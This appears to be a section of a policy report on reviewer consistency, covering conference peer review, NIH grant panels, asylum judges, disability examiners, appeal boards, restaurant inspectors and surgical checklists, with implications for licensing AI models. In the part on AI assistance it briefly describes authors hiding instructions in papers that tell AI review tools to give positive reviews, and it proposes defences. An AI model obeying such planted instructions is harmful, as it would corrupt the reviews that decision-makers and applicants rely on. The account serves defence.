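Beygelzimer and colleagues tested part of this by moving the acceptance cutoff. If the conference had also accepted every rejected paper that area chairs marked as a possible acceptance, the acceptance rate would have risen from 22.7% to 34.4%. The committees would have disagreed on 29.4% of papers, which is only 35% better than chance, the same as with the original cutoff. Greater selectivity would have made the committees less consistent. Each committee picked about 3% of papers for special presentation, and only three papers were on both lists.

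Reviewers also disagreed about which papers to flag for a separate ethics review, a decision that had no quota. One set of committees flagged 23 of the duplicated papers and the other flagged 22, but they had only three papers in common. The two sets agreed on more than 95% of papers because they flagged so few, yet about 93% of the flagged papers had a flag from only one set. Reviewers were unsure what deserved a flag, so clearer instructions might have helped. But a license reviewer who has to decide whether a risk is "material" would face a similar problem.

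A fixed standard doesn't guarantee agreement on grants either. *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding* applied a hypothetical funding cutoff to reviewers' scores. Pairs of reviewers agreed on 81–82% of the weaker applications but only 33–35% of the strongest, whether or not they were more expert in the subject. The reviewers didn't know about the cutoff, so they might have agreed more if asked to apply it.

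An absolute standard would probably reduce the total number of disagreements if most models passed easily, but it would make each refusal less reliable. If two panels had the same correlation as the NeurIPS committees and each approved nine models in ten, they would disagree on about 12% of applications under the same statistical model as before, roughly half the NeurIPS rate. But each would have approved about 62% of the models that the other refused. The rarer decision is the less repeatable one, which was acceptance at NeurIPS and would probably be refusal in licensing.

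Two other effects could raise the total again. A target acceptance rate leads strict and lenient committees to accept similar numbers of papers, and the two sets of committees in 2021 accepted 206 and 195. Patent examiners have no such target, and their grant rates vary widely. Licensing reviewers might not have one either. Developers would also know the standard and might do only enough safety work to meet it, which would put more applications near the cutoff.

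### Scores and later citations

Cortes and Lawrence point out that two committees could agree perfectly by accepting the papers with the most references. To see whether the 2014 scores measured anything useful, they counted the papers' citations seven years later. Among the 414 accepted papers, they found no significant correlation between scores and citations (0.05). They also traced 680 of the 1,264 rejected papers and found a weak but clear correlation (0.22). They concluded that reviewers were good at identifying poor papers and bad at identifying good ones.

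That conclusion is a little too strong. All the accepted papers had fairly high scores, and a correlation usually shrinks when the scores cover a narrow range. Among the rejected papers, a correlation of 0.22 means that scores accounted for only about 5% of the variation in citations. One rejected paper later received more citations than all but two of the accepted ones. Citations also partly measure fashion and publicity, and they don't show whether a proof is correct.

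Studies of research grants have found a similar pattern. *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* describes an analysis of 130,000 US health grants in which grants with better review scores had more citations and patents. A reanalysis found that this was true only of the top 2% of scores. Between the top 2% and the top 20%, the usual funding cutoff, scores predicted success hardly better than chance.

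A licensing agency's main task is to stop dangerous models, so spotting weak work matters more than ranking strong work. The evidence gives some reason to expect that reviewers could recognize a plainly inadequate application. They would have more trouble near the cutoff. Later events would also reveal their mistakes there less readily than citations revealed those of the NeurIPS reviewers, since a model that never causes a catastrophe may still have been dangerous.

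### Grant reviewers working alone

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) asks a few scientists to read each grant application and score it from 1 (best) to 9, then convenes a larger panel. Elizabeth Pier and colleagues recruited experienced NIH reviewers to repeat this process with 25 real applications for cancer research. The NIH had funded 16 of them on first submission and the other nine after revision. The reviewers read the original versions.

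In a 2018 study, Pier and colleagues looked at the scores and written critiques that 43 reviewers produced before they met. They estimated the reviewers' agreement at zero, meaning that two reviewers of the same application agreed no more than two reviewers of different applications. Pier explains in Hamilton (2018), *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great*, that each reviewer was consistent in turning strengths and weaknesses into a score, but that reviewers differed in how they did this.

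Erosheva, Martinková and Lee (2021), in *When zero may not be zero*, showed that the choice of applications could have produced this result. All 25 eventually won funding, so they were roughly the top 18% of what the NIH receives. When applications are about equally good, small differences of opinion between reviewers dominate the scores. Erosheva and colleagues also used scores from the full range of applications, including a random sample of 2,076 NIH applications, and found reliability above 0.6 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

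Their criticism is sound, so the 2018 study does not show that grant review is a lottery. But its narrow range of applications may be closer to what reviewers of frontier AI would see than the full range is. If only a few leading developers applied, with similar models and well-prepared safety cases, their applications might differ as little as the 25 grants did. Reviewers might then disagree about two careful developers, even if they could easily tell a careful developer from a reckless one.

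Most estimates for single grant reviewers lie between these extremes. *What do we know about grant peer review in the health sciences?* cites correlations between reviewers of 0.19 to 0.23 in three datasets. Under the model in the first section, two reviewers with a correlation of 0.2 who each approved half of all applications would disagree on about 44% of them. One exception is *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions*, which found high agreement among reviewers in a large European Union program, both before and after they conferred.

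### What discussion does to agreement

A panel should be more reliable than one reviewer because individual errors partly cancel out. For example, if three reviewers each make the wrong decision 20% of the time and their errors are unrelated, a majority vote is wrong only about 10% of the time. If two of them always follow the third, the vote is unanimous and still wrong 20% of the time. Discussion can move a panel toward the second situation because it makes the members' judgments depend on one another.

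Pier, Raclaw and colleagues (2017), in *'Your comments are meaner than your score'*, tested this with the same 25 applications. They divided 42 reviewers among four panels, filmed the meetings, and compared scores before and after discussion. The panels followed NIH practice and discussed only the applications whose initial scores were in the top half. The table shows agreement on those applications, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

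| Scores | Agreement within panels | Agreement between panels |
|---|---|---|
| Assigned reviewers, before discussion | −0.22 | −0.01 |
| Assigned reviewers, after discussion | 0.55 | 0.10 |
| Whole panel, after discussion | 0.67 | −0.05 |

Discussion led reviewers on the same panel to agree, but produced almost no agreement between panels. For example, one application initially received an average score of 3.0 from its assigned reviewers on each of two panels. At the end of one panel's discussion, all three reviewers announced a 4. The chair remarked that this was a very good score for an application with such serious problems, and all three changed it to a worse score of 5. The other panel's three reviewers also ended in complete agreement, but their average stayed at 3.0, so someone who watched only one meeting would not have seen the disagreement.

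Pier and colleagues went further and concluded that discussion made different panels agree less, but their study much better supports the weaker claim that discussion fails to bring panels together. The fall they reported in agreement between panels, from 0.23 to −0.05, compares a figure for all the applications with one for only those that were discussed. On the same set of applications, agreement was near zero both before and after discussion. The gap between the highest and lowest panel did widen after discussion, from 0.7 to 1.3 points on average, but only 12 applications went before more than one panel, and the change fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

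Larger tests had similar results. In Finland, researchers randomly assigned 30 reviewers to two panels that judged the same 65 grant applications, and discussion did not make the results more reliable. At NeurIPS in 2021, the correlation between two committees' average scores for the same papers was 0.575 before discussion and author replies, and 0.586 afterward.

Dependence between reviewers may also explain why the two committees in the 2014 data agreed less than expected. Once corrected for reviewers' generosity, Cortes and Lawrence's figures imply a correlation of 0.5 between two reviewers of the same paper. Averaging three independent reviewers should cut the effect of personal opinion to a third, so the two committees' averages should have had a correlation of 0.75, but the actual figure was 0.55. Reviewers on the same committee could see one another's comments, so some of their agreement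 probably came from mutual influence. If so, an agency that measured consistency within its own panels would overestimate how often a different panel would agree.

Psychologists think this influence may arise because people treat a colleague's view as information or because they want the colleague's approval. In Pier and colleagues' panels, reviewers changed their scores more often in meetings where colleagues challenged them more, but four meetings are too few to show that the challenges caused the changes. Reviewers can influence each other without one of them dominating. Huang cites a large randomized trial of conference reviewing that found no evidence that the person who opened the discussion had an outsized effect on the outcome.

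Discussion still lets a reviewer who has found an incorrect proof show it to colleagues who missed it, a benefit that these scores don't capture. Someone reviewing an AI system could do the same with a faulty test. To keep the initial judgments independent, an agency could ask each reviewer for a written score and reasons before the meeting, and keep these on file with any later changes. Members of the FDA's advisory committees, by contrast, vote after hearing one another speak.

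For difficult cases, an agency could use two panels that work separately. Australia's main health research funder tried this in a randomized trial, and *What works for peer review and decision-making in research funding* reports that it improved both agreement and the reliability of funding decisions. Using two panels need not double the cost if each is simpler. In another Australian test, described in *Peer review of health research funding proposals*, two kinds of simplified panel reached the same decision as the official process on 72–74% of applications, at an estimated saving of 34–78%. The cheaper kind held no meeting. Much of the agreement with the official process would occur by chance, because funders reject most applications.

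### Growth, AI assistance and gaming

Submissions to ICLR, another large machine-learning conference, rose from 489 in 2017 to 11,663 in 2025. Huang used the public scores to simulate a second committee for each paper and estimated that it would have changed 20–25% of decisions, with no clear trend over the nine years, although many researchers had expected such growth to make decisions more arbitrary. The estimate is probably a little low. Under conditions like those of the 2021 NeurIPS experiment, with four reviewers per paper, Huang's method predicted 21.9% disagreement, while the actual figure was 26.6%. Still, this study and the two NeurIPS experiments suggest that a review system can grow a great deal without becoming much less consistent if it can recruit enough reviewers.

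ICLR has also tested AI feedback for reviewers. *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (2025) describes a randomized trial in which an AI system commented on more than 20,000 reviews about an hour after reviewers submitted them. Only the reviewer and the program chairs could see the comments, and the reviewer could ignore them. About 27% of the reviewers who received feedback revised their reviews. The revised reviews were longer, and researchers who did not know which version was which judged them more informative. The trial aimed to reduce vague reviews and did not test whether two committees would agree more often. But vague reviews make it hard to see why reviewers disagree, so an AI licensing office could use similar feedback to encourage its reviewers to explain their conclusions.

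Some reviewers have gone further and let AI write their reviews. Pangram, which makes AI-detection software, estimated that AI had written about a fifth of the reviews for ICLR 2026. Some authors have responded by hiding instructions for AI tools in their papers. In July 2025 Nikkei Asia reported finding instructions to give a positive review, in white or tiny text, in 17 preprints from 14 institutions. If every license reviewer relied on the same AI tool, a trick like this could mislead all of them at once. An agency could guard against this trick by removing hidden text from each application and having at least one reviewer work without the tool.

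In 2021 the computer scientist Michael Littman described collusion at conferences that let reviewers say which papers they would like to review. Groups of authors used this to obtain and praise one another's papers. Few people are qualified to judge a frontier model, and many of them know one another, so a licensing agency would be vulnerable to similar favor-trading. It could assign applications at random among qualified reviewers with no ties to the applicant, rather than let reviewers request them.

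## Asylum and benefits decisions and the effect of appeals

The NeurIPS organizers measured disagreement by giving the same papers to two committees. Asylum and disability offices rarely have two reviewers judge the same case independently, but their records are better for measuring leniency. These offices decide enormous numbers of cases, usually with a yes or no, and assign many of them to reviewers more or less by chance. They also have several layers of appeal, so researchers can check whether appeals reduce the differences between the first reviewers' decisions.

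### One asylum office, many grant rates

Asylum seekers in the United States must show a well-founded fear of persecution in their home country, on grounds such as religion or political opinion. Some apply to an asylum officer at a regional office of the Department of Homeland Security. The officer can refer the case to an immigration judge instead of granting asylum. People already facing deportation apply directly to a judge. Like a license reviewer, the officer or judge must use incomplete evidence to estimate the chance of a future harm. The Supreme Court suggested in 1987 that a one-in-ten chance of persecution could be enough, but officers and judges have no reliable way to calculate an individual applicant's chance.

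Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag (2007), in *Refugee Roulette*, analyzed 133,000 decisions by 884 asylum officers and 140,000 by 225 immigration judges. To compare similar cases, they looked at applicants of the same nationality within the same office. In one regional office, officers' grant rates for Chinese applicants ranged from 0% to 68%. In Miami's immigration court, one judge granted asylum to 5% of Colombian applicants and another to 88%. If those two judges received similar cases, they would have disagreed on at least 83% of them.

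Comparing the highest and lowest of two dozen Miami judges exaggerates the typical difference, but the disparities went well beyond a few outliers. Half of the Miami judges had grant rates for Colombians more than 50% above or below the court's average. (If the average were 40%, that would mean below 20% or above 60%.) The same was true of 60% of the officers who decided Chinese cases in that regional office. Ramji-Nogales and colleagues also found that an applicant's chances varied strongly with the judge's gender and earlier career, and with the quality of the applicant's lawyer.

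These comparisons depend on random assignment. Court officials say they assign asylum cases randomly within a court, according to TRAC, a nonpartisan research project that publishes each immigration judge's record. But some judges hear more cases from people in detention, or from one country, so the raw gaps between judges partly reflect different caseloads.

GAO, Congress's auditor, has twice tried to adjust for such differences. Its first study covered 19 courts that handled almost 90% of asylum cases between October 1994 and April 2007, and adjusted for nine factors, including nationality, whether the applicant had a lawyer, and the judge's gender and experience. Among people who had first applied to an asylum officer, those in San Francisco were still 12 times more likely to win asylum than those in Atlanta. Applicants are not distributed between those cities at random, so some of that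 gap may come from differences in their claims that GAO could not measure.

GAO's *Asylum* (2016) covered 595,795 applications and compared individual judges. For 2008 to 2014, it estimated that the chance of asylum for an applicant with average characteristics would vary between judges by 47 percentage points if the applicant had first applied to an asylum officer, and by 57 points if the applicant applied as a defense against deportation. Differences in caseloads explain some of the raw variation, but very large differences between judges remain.

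### Disability examiners

Social Security Disability Insurance pays benefits to Americans whose health prevents them from working. Examiners in state agencies make the initial decision, mostly from medical and employment records. Maestas, Mullen and Strand (2013), in *Does Disability Insurance Receipt Discourage Work?*, linked applications to their examiners and compared the examiners' approval rates. They treated assignment as random only after adjusting for applicants' observable characteristics.

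An estimated 23% of applicants for disability benefits would have been approved by some examiners and rejected by others. Disability examiners seem to agree much more than asylum judges do, perhaps because they have medical records to check and more detailed criteria to apply.

Maestas and colleagues then used the differences between examiners to estimate how leniency affected employment. Without benefits, the marginal applicants' employment rate would have been 28 percentage points higher, so lenient examiners were approving some people who could have worked. But for roughly seven in ten marginal applicants, benefits apparently made no difference to whether they worked, so most of the extra approvals were not obvious mistakes.

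### Quotas, dismissals and a 5% grant rate

The wide differences between immigration judges had not narrowed by 2025. TRAC's *Immigration Court Asylum Grant Rates Cut in Half* (2025) covers about six years of decisions up to August 2025. Judges' grant rates ranged from 4.8% to 97.1% in San Francisco and from 2.6% to 92.4% in New York City. Timing may account for part of these gaps, because a judge who decided most cases in 2021 worked in a more generous period than one who started in 2024.

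The national grant rate then fell to 5.5% in June 2026. It had been over 50% earlier in President Biden's term and 32% at its end, according to TRAC's *Asylum Denials Rise to 94% Amid the Remaking of the Immigration Court* (2026). Over two fiscal years, 279 judges resigned or lost their jobs, equal to about 38% of the judges employed at the end of fiscal year 2024. The Washington Examiner's *How Trump reshaped immigration court to crush asylum* reports that the administration removed judges with high grant rates. Bloomberg Law reported in February that officials had told new judges to grant asylum only in rare circumstances, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project (2026).

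New judges explain only part of the fall. TRAC identified 130 judges who decided asylum cases throughout fiscal years 2021 to 2026. Three quarters denied a larger share in 2026 than in 2021, and their denial rates rose by an average of 33 percentage points. They may have feared dismissal, followed new legal rulings or received weaker cases, but the figures don't show which of these caused the rise.

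Two judges who each grant 5.5% of cases can disagree on at most 11% of them, so the courts have almost certainly become more consistent. But this is only because judges now refuse nearly everyone, much as Gujarat's auditors agreed because they passed nearly every plant. The law professor Stephen Legomsky warned against drastic remedies in his response to *Refugee Roulette*. He argued that people sometimes have to live with inconsistent decisions, according to Washington University in St. Louis' *Repairing the U.S. asylum system*. *Refugee Roulette* rejected quotas for grant rates and recommended better training and more independent appeals.

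Quotas for speed can also change decisions. In October 2018 the Justice Department began requiring each immigration judge to complete 700 cases a year, with no more than 15% overturned on appeal. *How the Trump Administration’s Quota Policy Transformed Immigration Judging* (Boyd, Blasingame and colleagues, 2024) compared similar cases decided shortly before and after the change. Judges ordered more deportations under the quota, both of people who missed their hearings and of people whose cases they heard in full. The increase was largest among judges who had previously been least inclined to order deportation, so the quota probably narrowed the differences between judges.

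This evidence is weaker than a comparison of randomly assigned judges, because other policies changed around the same time. Hausman, Ho and colleagues (2022), in *Executive Control of Agency Adjudication*, declined to estimate the quota's effect because they saw no credible way to isolate it. Still, the patent studies suggest that time pressure works against whoever has the burden of proof. Asylum applicants have that burden, so the increase is what one would expect.

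The department dropped the individual quotas in 2021. *Case Priorities and Immigration Court Performance Measures* (Owen, 2025) set targets for whole courts instead, such as finishing 95% of ordinary deportation cases within a year when the person is not detained. Owen, the courts' acting director, said individual quotas were unnecessary because judges had completed an average of about 958 cases each in fiscal year 2024 without them.

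### Why immigration appeals left the gaps in place

Anyone whom an immigration judge orders deported can appeal to the Board of Immigration Appeals. In *The failure of immigration appeals*, Hausman found that the board did not correct unusually strict judges, so appeals did not reduce how much the outcome depended on which judge heard the case. He used records of over 2 million cases from the early 1990s to 2014 and studied people who were never detained. Stanford University's *Immigration appeals process lacks consistency, fairness, Stanford research shows* (2015) reports that some judges ordered deportation up to three times as often as their colleagues, yet the board was no more likely to reverse them.

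Hausman's explanation is that strict judges also tend to be impatient, and in some courts they finish a case months or even years sooner than others would. Immigrants need that time to find a lawyer and raise thousands of dollars to pay one. Those without lawyers rarely appeal, so the board seldom sees the deportation orders that most need checking. It mostly reviews decisions by more patient judges, who are also more generous.

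Appeals can widen the gap between strict and lenient judges if applicants refused by the strict judges appeal less often. Suppose a strict judge refuses 80 of 100 similar cases, a lenient judge refuses 40, and the appeals board reverses a quarter of the refusals it reviews. If everyone appeals, the refusals fall to 60 and 30, and the gap shrinks from 40 cases to 30. But if only a tenth of the strict judge's refused applicants appeal, compared with half of the lenient judge's, the refusals fall to 78 and 35, and the gap grows to 43.

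The board's own rules made the problem worse. It would overturn a judge's refusal to postpone a hearing only if the immigrant showed that the refusal had harmed the case. Hausman points out that the people most harmed, those who never found a lawyer, are the least able to show that harm or to appeal. He recommends changing this rule, providing lawyers at public expense, and having the board review a random sample of unappealed cases, including decisions about postponements.

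A later experiment supports one step in his argument. In *Legal Representation in Immigration Courts*, Benson, Coviello and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned law students to observe immigration judges. When an observer was present, judges were more likely to adjourn a first hearing so that the immigrant could look for a lawyer. Judges evidently have a choice about how much time to allow.

Gonzalez and Mayes-Osterman (2026) report in *Breakneck pace in immigration courts is driving up deportation orders* that the time many immigrants get to prepare has since fallen from about six months to often little more than one, and that record numbers are missing their hearings. The Justice Department says that delays hurt immigrants with valid claims and that judges still handle cases fairly. The government also tried to cut the deadline for appeals from 30 days to 10, but a court struck down that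 change in March 2026, according to AILA's *EOIR Issues Policy Memo on Deadline for Appealing an Immigration Judge Decision* (2026).

In fiscal year 2026, the courts completed nearly 974,000 cases and the board nearly 46,400, according to EOIR (2026), the Justice Department office that runs both. That is about one board decision for every 21 court decisions. The two counts cover different cases because appeals take time, but the board clearly reviews only a small part of the judges' work. If Hausman is right about the importance of time, that part has probably become even less representative.

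### A randomized test of quality review

Reviewing cases at random, as Hausman proposed, solves the problem of who appeals, but a program at the Board of Veterans' Appeals showed that it does not guarantee better decisions. The board hears veterans' appeals of decisions on their benefits, and veterans who lose there can go to a federal court, the Court of Appeals for Veterans Claims.

For nearly 15 years, the board randomly selected 5–10% of its judges' draft decisions for quality review. Full-time staff attorneys read these drafts. When they found a legal error, they wrote to the judge, who could correct it before the board issued the decision. One goal of the program was to reduce the number of cases the court sent back.

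*Quality Review of Mass Adjudication* (Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues, 2019) evaluated the program using nearly 600,000 cases. Because the board chose drafts for review at random, the researchers could measure the effect of review by comparing how often veterans appealed reviewed and unreviewed decisions, and how often the court reversed them. They found no appreciable difference in either, and their estimates were precise enough to make a large benefit unlikely.

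The researchers blame the design of the quality review program. The board also used the reviews to calculate an accuracy rate, which it reported as a measure of its performance. Each error the attorneys recorded lowered that rate, so the board had a reason to overlook errors that the court might later find. The board kept claiming 94% accuracy, a figure the researchers concluded was wrong (Medical Xpress, 2019). David Ames, a co-author who had once run the quality review office, called it "an essentially arbitrary number". Ho and Marcus add in *When the VA misrepresents performance, veterans suffer* that the program gave the board no incentive to improve.

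The comparison would miss any improvement shared by reviewed and unreviewed cases, as would happen if judges wrote all their decisions more carefully because any draft might be reviewed. It also can't detect benefits that the board wrongly granted, because only veterans can take the board to court. Even with these limitations, the comparison still counts against the claim that correcting individual drafts made them more likely to survive an appeal.

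The board still checks a random sample of draft decisions each month and tracks how the court rules on its decisions. GAO found that the board had not fully assessed the causes of its common errors. To get honest second reviews, an AI licensing agency could assign them to people whose own performance isn't measured by the error rate.

### When an appeal reduces inconsistency

Appeals can only correct reviewers whose decisions are appealed. Patent applicants usually have a lawyer and a direct financial interest, and their appeal board reverses strict examiners more often. A small AI company might not be able to afford an appeal, and a large one might rather change its model and reapply if the model would no longer be competitive by the time an appeal was decided. Selecting decisions at random would let the appeal body review such cases without waiting for a complaint. Hausman notes that the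 Appeals Council for Social Security already chooses some cases this way.

Allowing appeals only against refusals also raises the approval rate. In the first section's example, reviewers approve nine in ten models, and a second reviewer would approve 68% of those the first refused. If every refused developer appealed to a second reviewer who judged the file afresh, the final approval rate would rise from 90% to about 97%, even if the second reviewer was no better than the first. These appeals would correct many false refusals but no false approvals. In immigration court the government can appeal a grant of asylum, but no one represents patients in the FDA's dispute resolution. An AI licensing law could give a public advocate the right to challenge approvals, or require a second review of a random share of them.

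The appeal body must also be more consistent than the reviewers it corrects. Ramji-Nogales and colleagues examined 4,215 asylum decisions that federal appeals courts made in 2004 and 2005. The share of cases sent back ranged from about 2% in the Fourth Circuit, which covers Virginia and nearby states, to about 36% in the Seventh, which includes Chicago. The circuits receive different cases, but judges within the same circuit also voted differently, so the result of an appeal still depends partly on which judges happen to hear it. A single panel that heard every AI appeal would avoid differences between panels.

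Finally, first reviewers have to learn from appeal rulings, and they learn more from those that set a clear rule. The US attorney general can overrule the Board of Immigration Appeals and bind every immigration judge. Hausman and colleagues studied several such rulings from President Trump's first term. Those that set a clear rule, such as one that made asylum hard to obtain for victims of gang or domestic violence, had a large and immediate effect on judges' decisions. A ruling that raised a standard but left judges to decide how to apply it produced no immediate change. Similarly, an appeal ruling that a developer's safeguards were "inadequate" would give license reviewers little to apply to the next model, but they could all apply a ruling that named the missing test.

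*Rethinking Judicial Review of High Volume Agency Adjudication*, based on a study of disability claims, argues that federal judges should use the appeals they see to identify recurring problems and help the agency fix them. This works when there are thousands of similar appeals. A licensing office might see only a few a year, but with so few applications, it could have a second team review every decision, including approvals.

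## Inspectors, surgical teams and the effect of checklists

Unlike an appeal ruling that names one missing test, a checklist gives reviewers many clear rules at once. An AI licensing office could list everything reviewers must check before approving a model, such as whether the developer tested the version it plans to release. Restaurant inspectors and surgical teams have used checklists for years, and researchers have measured the results.

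### Inspectors late in the day

Restaurant inspectors compare a kitchen with a written health code and cite each violation they find. Ibanez and Toffel (2020), in *How Scheduling Can Bias Quality Assessment*, analyzed 12,017 US inspections and found that the number of violations cited also depends on the inspector's schedule. Inspectors cited fewer violations the more time they had already spent inspecting that day. They also cited fewer when a visit was likely to run past their usual finishing time. They cited more if the last place they visited had done badly, especially if it had got worse since its previous inspection.

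An earlier version, *Assessing the Quality of Quality Assessment* (2017), estimates the size of these effects. Each successive inspection in a day produced 3.15% fewer citations, and a visit that might prolong the shift produced 5.07% fewer. Each violation at one establishment raised the count at the next by 1.51%. Ibanez and Toffel checked whether inspectors left cleaner restaurants until later in the day and found that this did not explain the pattern.

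This is occasion noise, and it is fairly small. An inspector would cite about 9% fewer violations at the fourth inspection of the day than at the first, or about a fifth of a violation, since the average visit produced 2.4 citations. In their *Online Supplement*, Ibanez and Toffel estimate that countering these effects could raise citations by 11% in the best case, and that this could prevent 44% of US hospitalizations for foodborne illness. The second figure is doubtful because it relies on a study of restaurant grades in Los Angeles. Ho and Elias (2019) point out in *Making Street-Level Bureaucracy Work* that a huge salmonella outbreak before the grading began confounded that study.

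Familiarity can also make inspectors less strict. *Disclosure Policy Design and Regulatory Agent Behavior* (Makofske, 2022) cites research from Florida in which inspectors reported 13–18% fewer violations on a second visit to the same restaurant because they paid less attention. A person reviewing AI models would not get through four in a day, so fatigue might matter less. But a reviewer who stayed with one developer for years might also look less carefully.

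### A randomized trial of paired inspections

The best test of a remedy comes from King County, Washington, which includes Seattle and has about 11,000 licensed food businesses. Daniel Ho, a Stanford law professor, ran a randomized trial there with Becky Elias, who managed the county's food program. *Does Peer Review Work?* (Ho 2017) reports the results.

Ho and Elias randomly assigned half of the inspection staff to peer review. For 16 weeks, these inspectors spent one day a week on inspections with a randomly chosen colleague. They took turns leading the inspection, scored the violations separately, and then compared their scores. In weekly meetings, the group discussed the items that had caused the most disagreement, and the department wrote guidance on them. The other inspectors worked as before.

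Both inspectors in a pair saw the same kitchen at the same time, so each joint visit was a double review. They cited major items differently on 60% of visits. Some pairs disagreed about how serious a risk was, and others about what the code required. In one Seattle restaurant, two inspectors watched the staff make Caesar salad dressing with raw eggs and could not agree on whether it was a violation. Ho notes similar variation in nuclear safety, where the share of violations detected can range from under 10% to over 60%, depending on the inspector.

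The inspectors could have differed on 60% of visits and still agreed about most of the list. If two people agreed on 96.4% of individual items on a 25-item list, and their disagreements were unrelated, they would differ on at least one item in 60% of visits. A longer list gives reviewers more chances to disagree, which matters a great deal if one failed item is enough for a refusal.

To measure the effect of peer review, Ho compared more than 28,000 inspections that members of the two groups carried out alone. Those in the peer review group cited 17–19% more violations. Most of the increase came from inspectors who had previously been reluctant to cite anything, so the differences between inspectors appeared to shrink. Since no colleague was present on these visits, the inspectors were not citing more violations just to impress one.

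Ho and Elias acknowledge that substantial differences remained. The trial also had no independent check on which citations were correct. Some lenient inspectors may have already noticed the violations but only talked to the owner about them, in which case the trial partly changed what they wrote down. Because the group had joint visits, meetings and new guidance at the same time, nobody can tell which helped most.

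The King County result is still encouraging, because discussion among grant reviewers produced agreement within panels but not between them. The likely difference is that King County paired inspectors at random across the group and turned their disagreements into guidance that everyone could use on later visits, while a grant panel mostly settles the application in front of it.

*Managing Street-Level Arbitrariness* (Ho and Sherman, 2017) reviewed the research on making officials more consistent and identified the King County trial as the only randomized trial of peer review in a government agency. From limited evidence, it concluded that methods built into everyday work, including peer review and monitoring, succeed more often than audits and appeals after the fact. It found virtually no systematic evidence on training officials before they start. An AI licensing office could copy King County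 by having random pairs of reviewers judge the same file separately and then write guidance on the points where they disagreed. If it had too few applications, it could use old or invented ones.

### Whether the list itself helps

King County had also tested checklists by accident. When it revised its health code in 2005, it gave inspectors a checklist for critical violations, which made up roughly half of the total. Inspectors still had to recall the others, as they had done for all violations before the revision. Daniel Ho, Sam Sherman and Phil Wyman chose 15 violations whose wording and instructions had not changed, and compared how often inspectors cited them before and after the revision. The Cato Institute published a summary of their study.

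The data covered 95,087 inspections by 37 inspectors between 2001 and 2009. The researchers compared visits by the same inspector to the same establishment, and used the violations left off the checklist to control for general changes in hygiene or enforcement. The checklist had no appreciable effect on citations, and the sample was large enough to rule out even a moderate effect. Making a violation more prominent in the code had a pronounced effect on citations, even when the violation stayed the same.

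The study measured how often inspectors cited violations, not how often they agreed. A checklist could in principle bring lenient and strict inspectors closer together without changing the average citation rate. But inspectors who weren't forgetting items had little to gain from a reminder, and their disagreements in the later trial were mostly about how to interpret and weigh what they saw.

A checklist can also remind an inspector to check something without specifying how. Ray Solis, a King County inspector, routinely asked deli managers to take their meat slicers apart. A year earlier, a slicer that looked spotless but was dirty inside had contributed to a salmonella outbreak. Two inspectors could both mark such a slicer as checked even if only one had opened it. Similarly, "the developer tested the model's safeguards" could describe an afternoon of obvious requests or months of attacks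 by experts.

### The surgical checklist dispute

Much of the enthusiasm for checklists comes from surgery. The World Health Organization's 19-item list prompts the team to confirm the patient's identity and the site of the operation, give antibiotics on time, and count the sponges, among other things. In 2009 Alex Haynes and colleagues reported results from eight hospitals around the world that adopted it. Deaths fell from 1.5% of patients to 0.8%, and complications from 11% to 7%, according to Patient Safety Solutions' *What's New in the Patient Safety World*.

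Ontario then required its hospitals to use surgical checklists. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared outcomes at 101 hospitals in the three months before and after adoption. Complications barely changed, from 3.86% to 3.82%. Deaths fell from 0.71% to 0.65%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The data are compatible with a reduction in the odds of death of up to about 20%, but not with the near halving that Haynes and colleagues had found.

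Defenders of the checklist replied that many Ontario teams weren't really using it. Lucian Leape of Harvard doubted hospitals' reports of almost perfect compliance, according to The Hospitalist's *Self-reported ‘100%’ compliance unlikely*. *Suboptimal compliance with surgical safety checklists in Colorado* reports that observers also found incomplete use, which varied by surgical specialty. *International Perspectives on Modifications to the Surgical Safety Checklist* contrasts Ontario's rapid rollout, which had little organized support, with a sustained program in South Carolina that cut deaths by 22%. The South Carolina hospitals volunteered, however, so they may already have been more committed to improvement.

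Skeptics can reply that the first study was the misleading one. It had no comparison group, and its hospitals changed how their teams worked together as well as adding a checklist. Their results also improved even though teams didn't complete every item, which suggests the checklist was not the only cause. Ontario's patients had far fewer recorded complications to begin with, which left less room for improvement.

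Later research has not settled whether the checklist makes surgery safer. *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved by the World Health Organization Surgical Safety*, a review of 25 studies, found mixed results. In *Safety of surgery*, González Mariño (2024) assessed three meta-analyses that relied mostly on observational studies. All three linked the checklist to fewer deaths and complications, but González Mariño rated confidence in their results as "critically low" because of weaknesses in the analyses.

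The Ontario result is strong evidence that requiring people to use a checklist does not reliably produce the large benefits reported in early studies. Poor compliance is a plausible reason, but it does not strengthen the case for a mandate, because a mandate's benefits depend on the compliance it actually gets. A licensing checklist would also have to do more than a surgical one. Everyone in the operating room already agrees that the surgeon should operate on the correct knee, so the list only has to make sure that someone checks.

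### Scoring the parts before the whole

Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein recommend "decision hygiene", habits that reduce noise without anyone having to identify the errors they prevent, much as handwashing removes unidentified germs. One of these habits, the mediating assessments protocol, breaks a large decision into smaller ones. Kahneman and Sibony developed it with the strategy researcher Dan Lovallo.

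Before looking at a case, the decision makers choose a handful of separate questions that together cover what matters. For an AI license, these might be the model's usefulness for biological attacks, its usefulness for cyberattacks, the strength of its safeguards, and the developer's ability to respond to misuse. Each question goes to different people if possible, and they answer it without knowing the answers to the others. They work from evidence and rate the case against comparable ones, for example by placing a model's safeguards in the top quarter of those the office has seen. The decision makers discuss the case as a whole only after every rating is in. They then use their judgment and do not have to follow a formula.

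The protocol is meant to stop an early impression from influencing the rest of the assessment. Suppose a reviewer averages five ratings, each with an error variance of 10. If the errors are uncorrelated, the error variance of the average is 2. If a good first impression raises all the ratings together, so that each pair of errors has a correlation of 0.5, the error variance of the average is 6.

This arithmetic works when strength in one area can make up for weakness in another. That often wouldn't be true for a safety license, because excellent cybersecurity doesn't make up for a model that helps people build biological weapons. Suppose a model must pass all five assessments, and a reviewer has an independent 5% chance of wrongly failing a safe model on each one. The reviewer would refuse 23% of safe models, and two such reviewers would disagree about 35% of them. Separate assessments would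 still show where the reviewers disagreed, but the office would need to recheck any single failed item before refusing a license.

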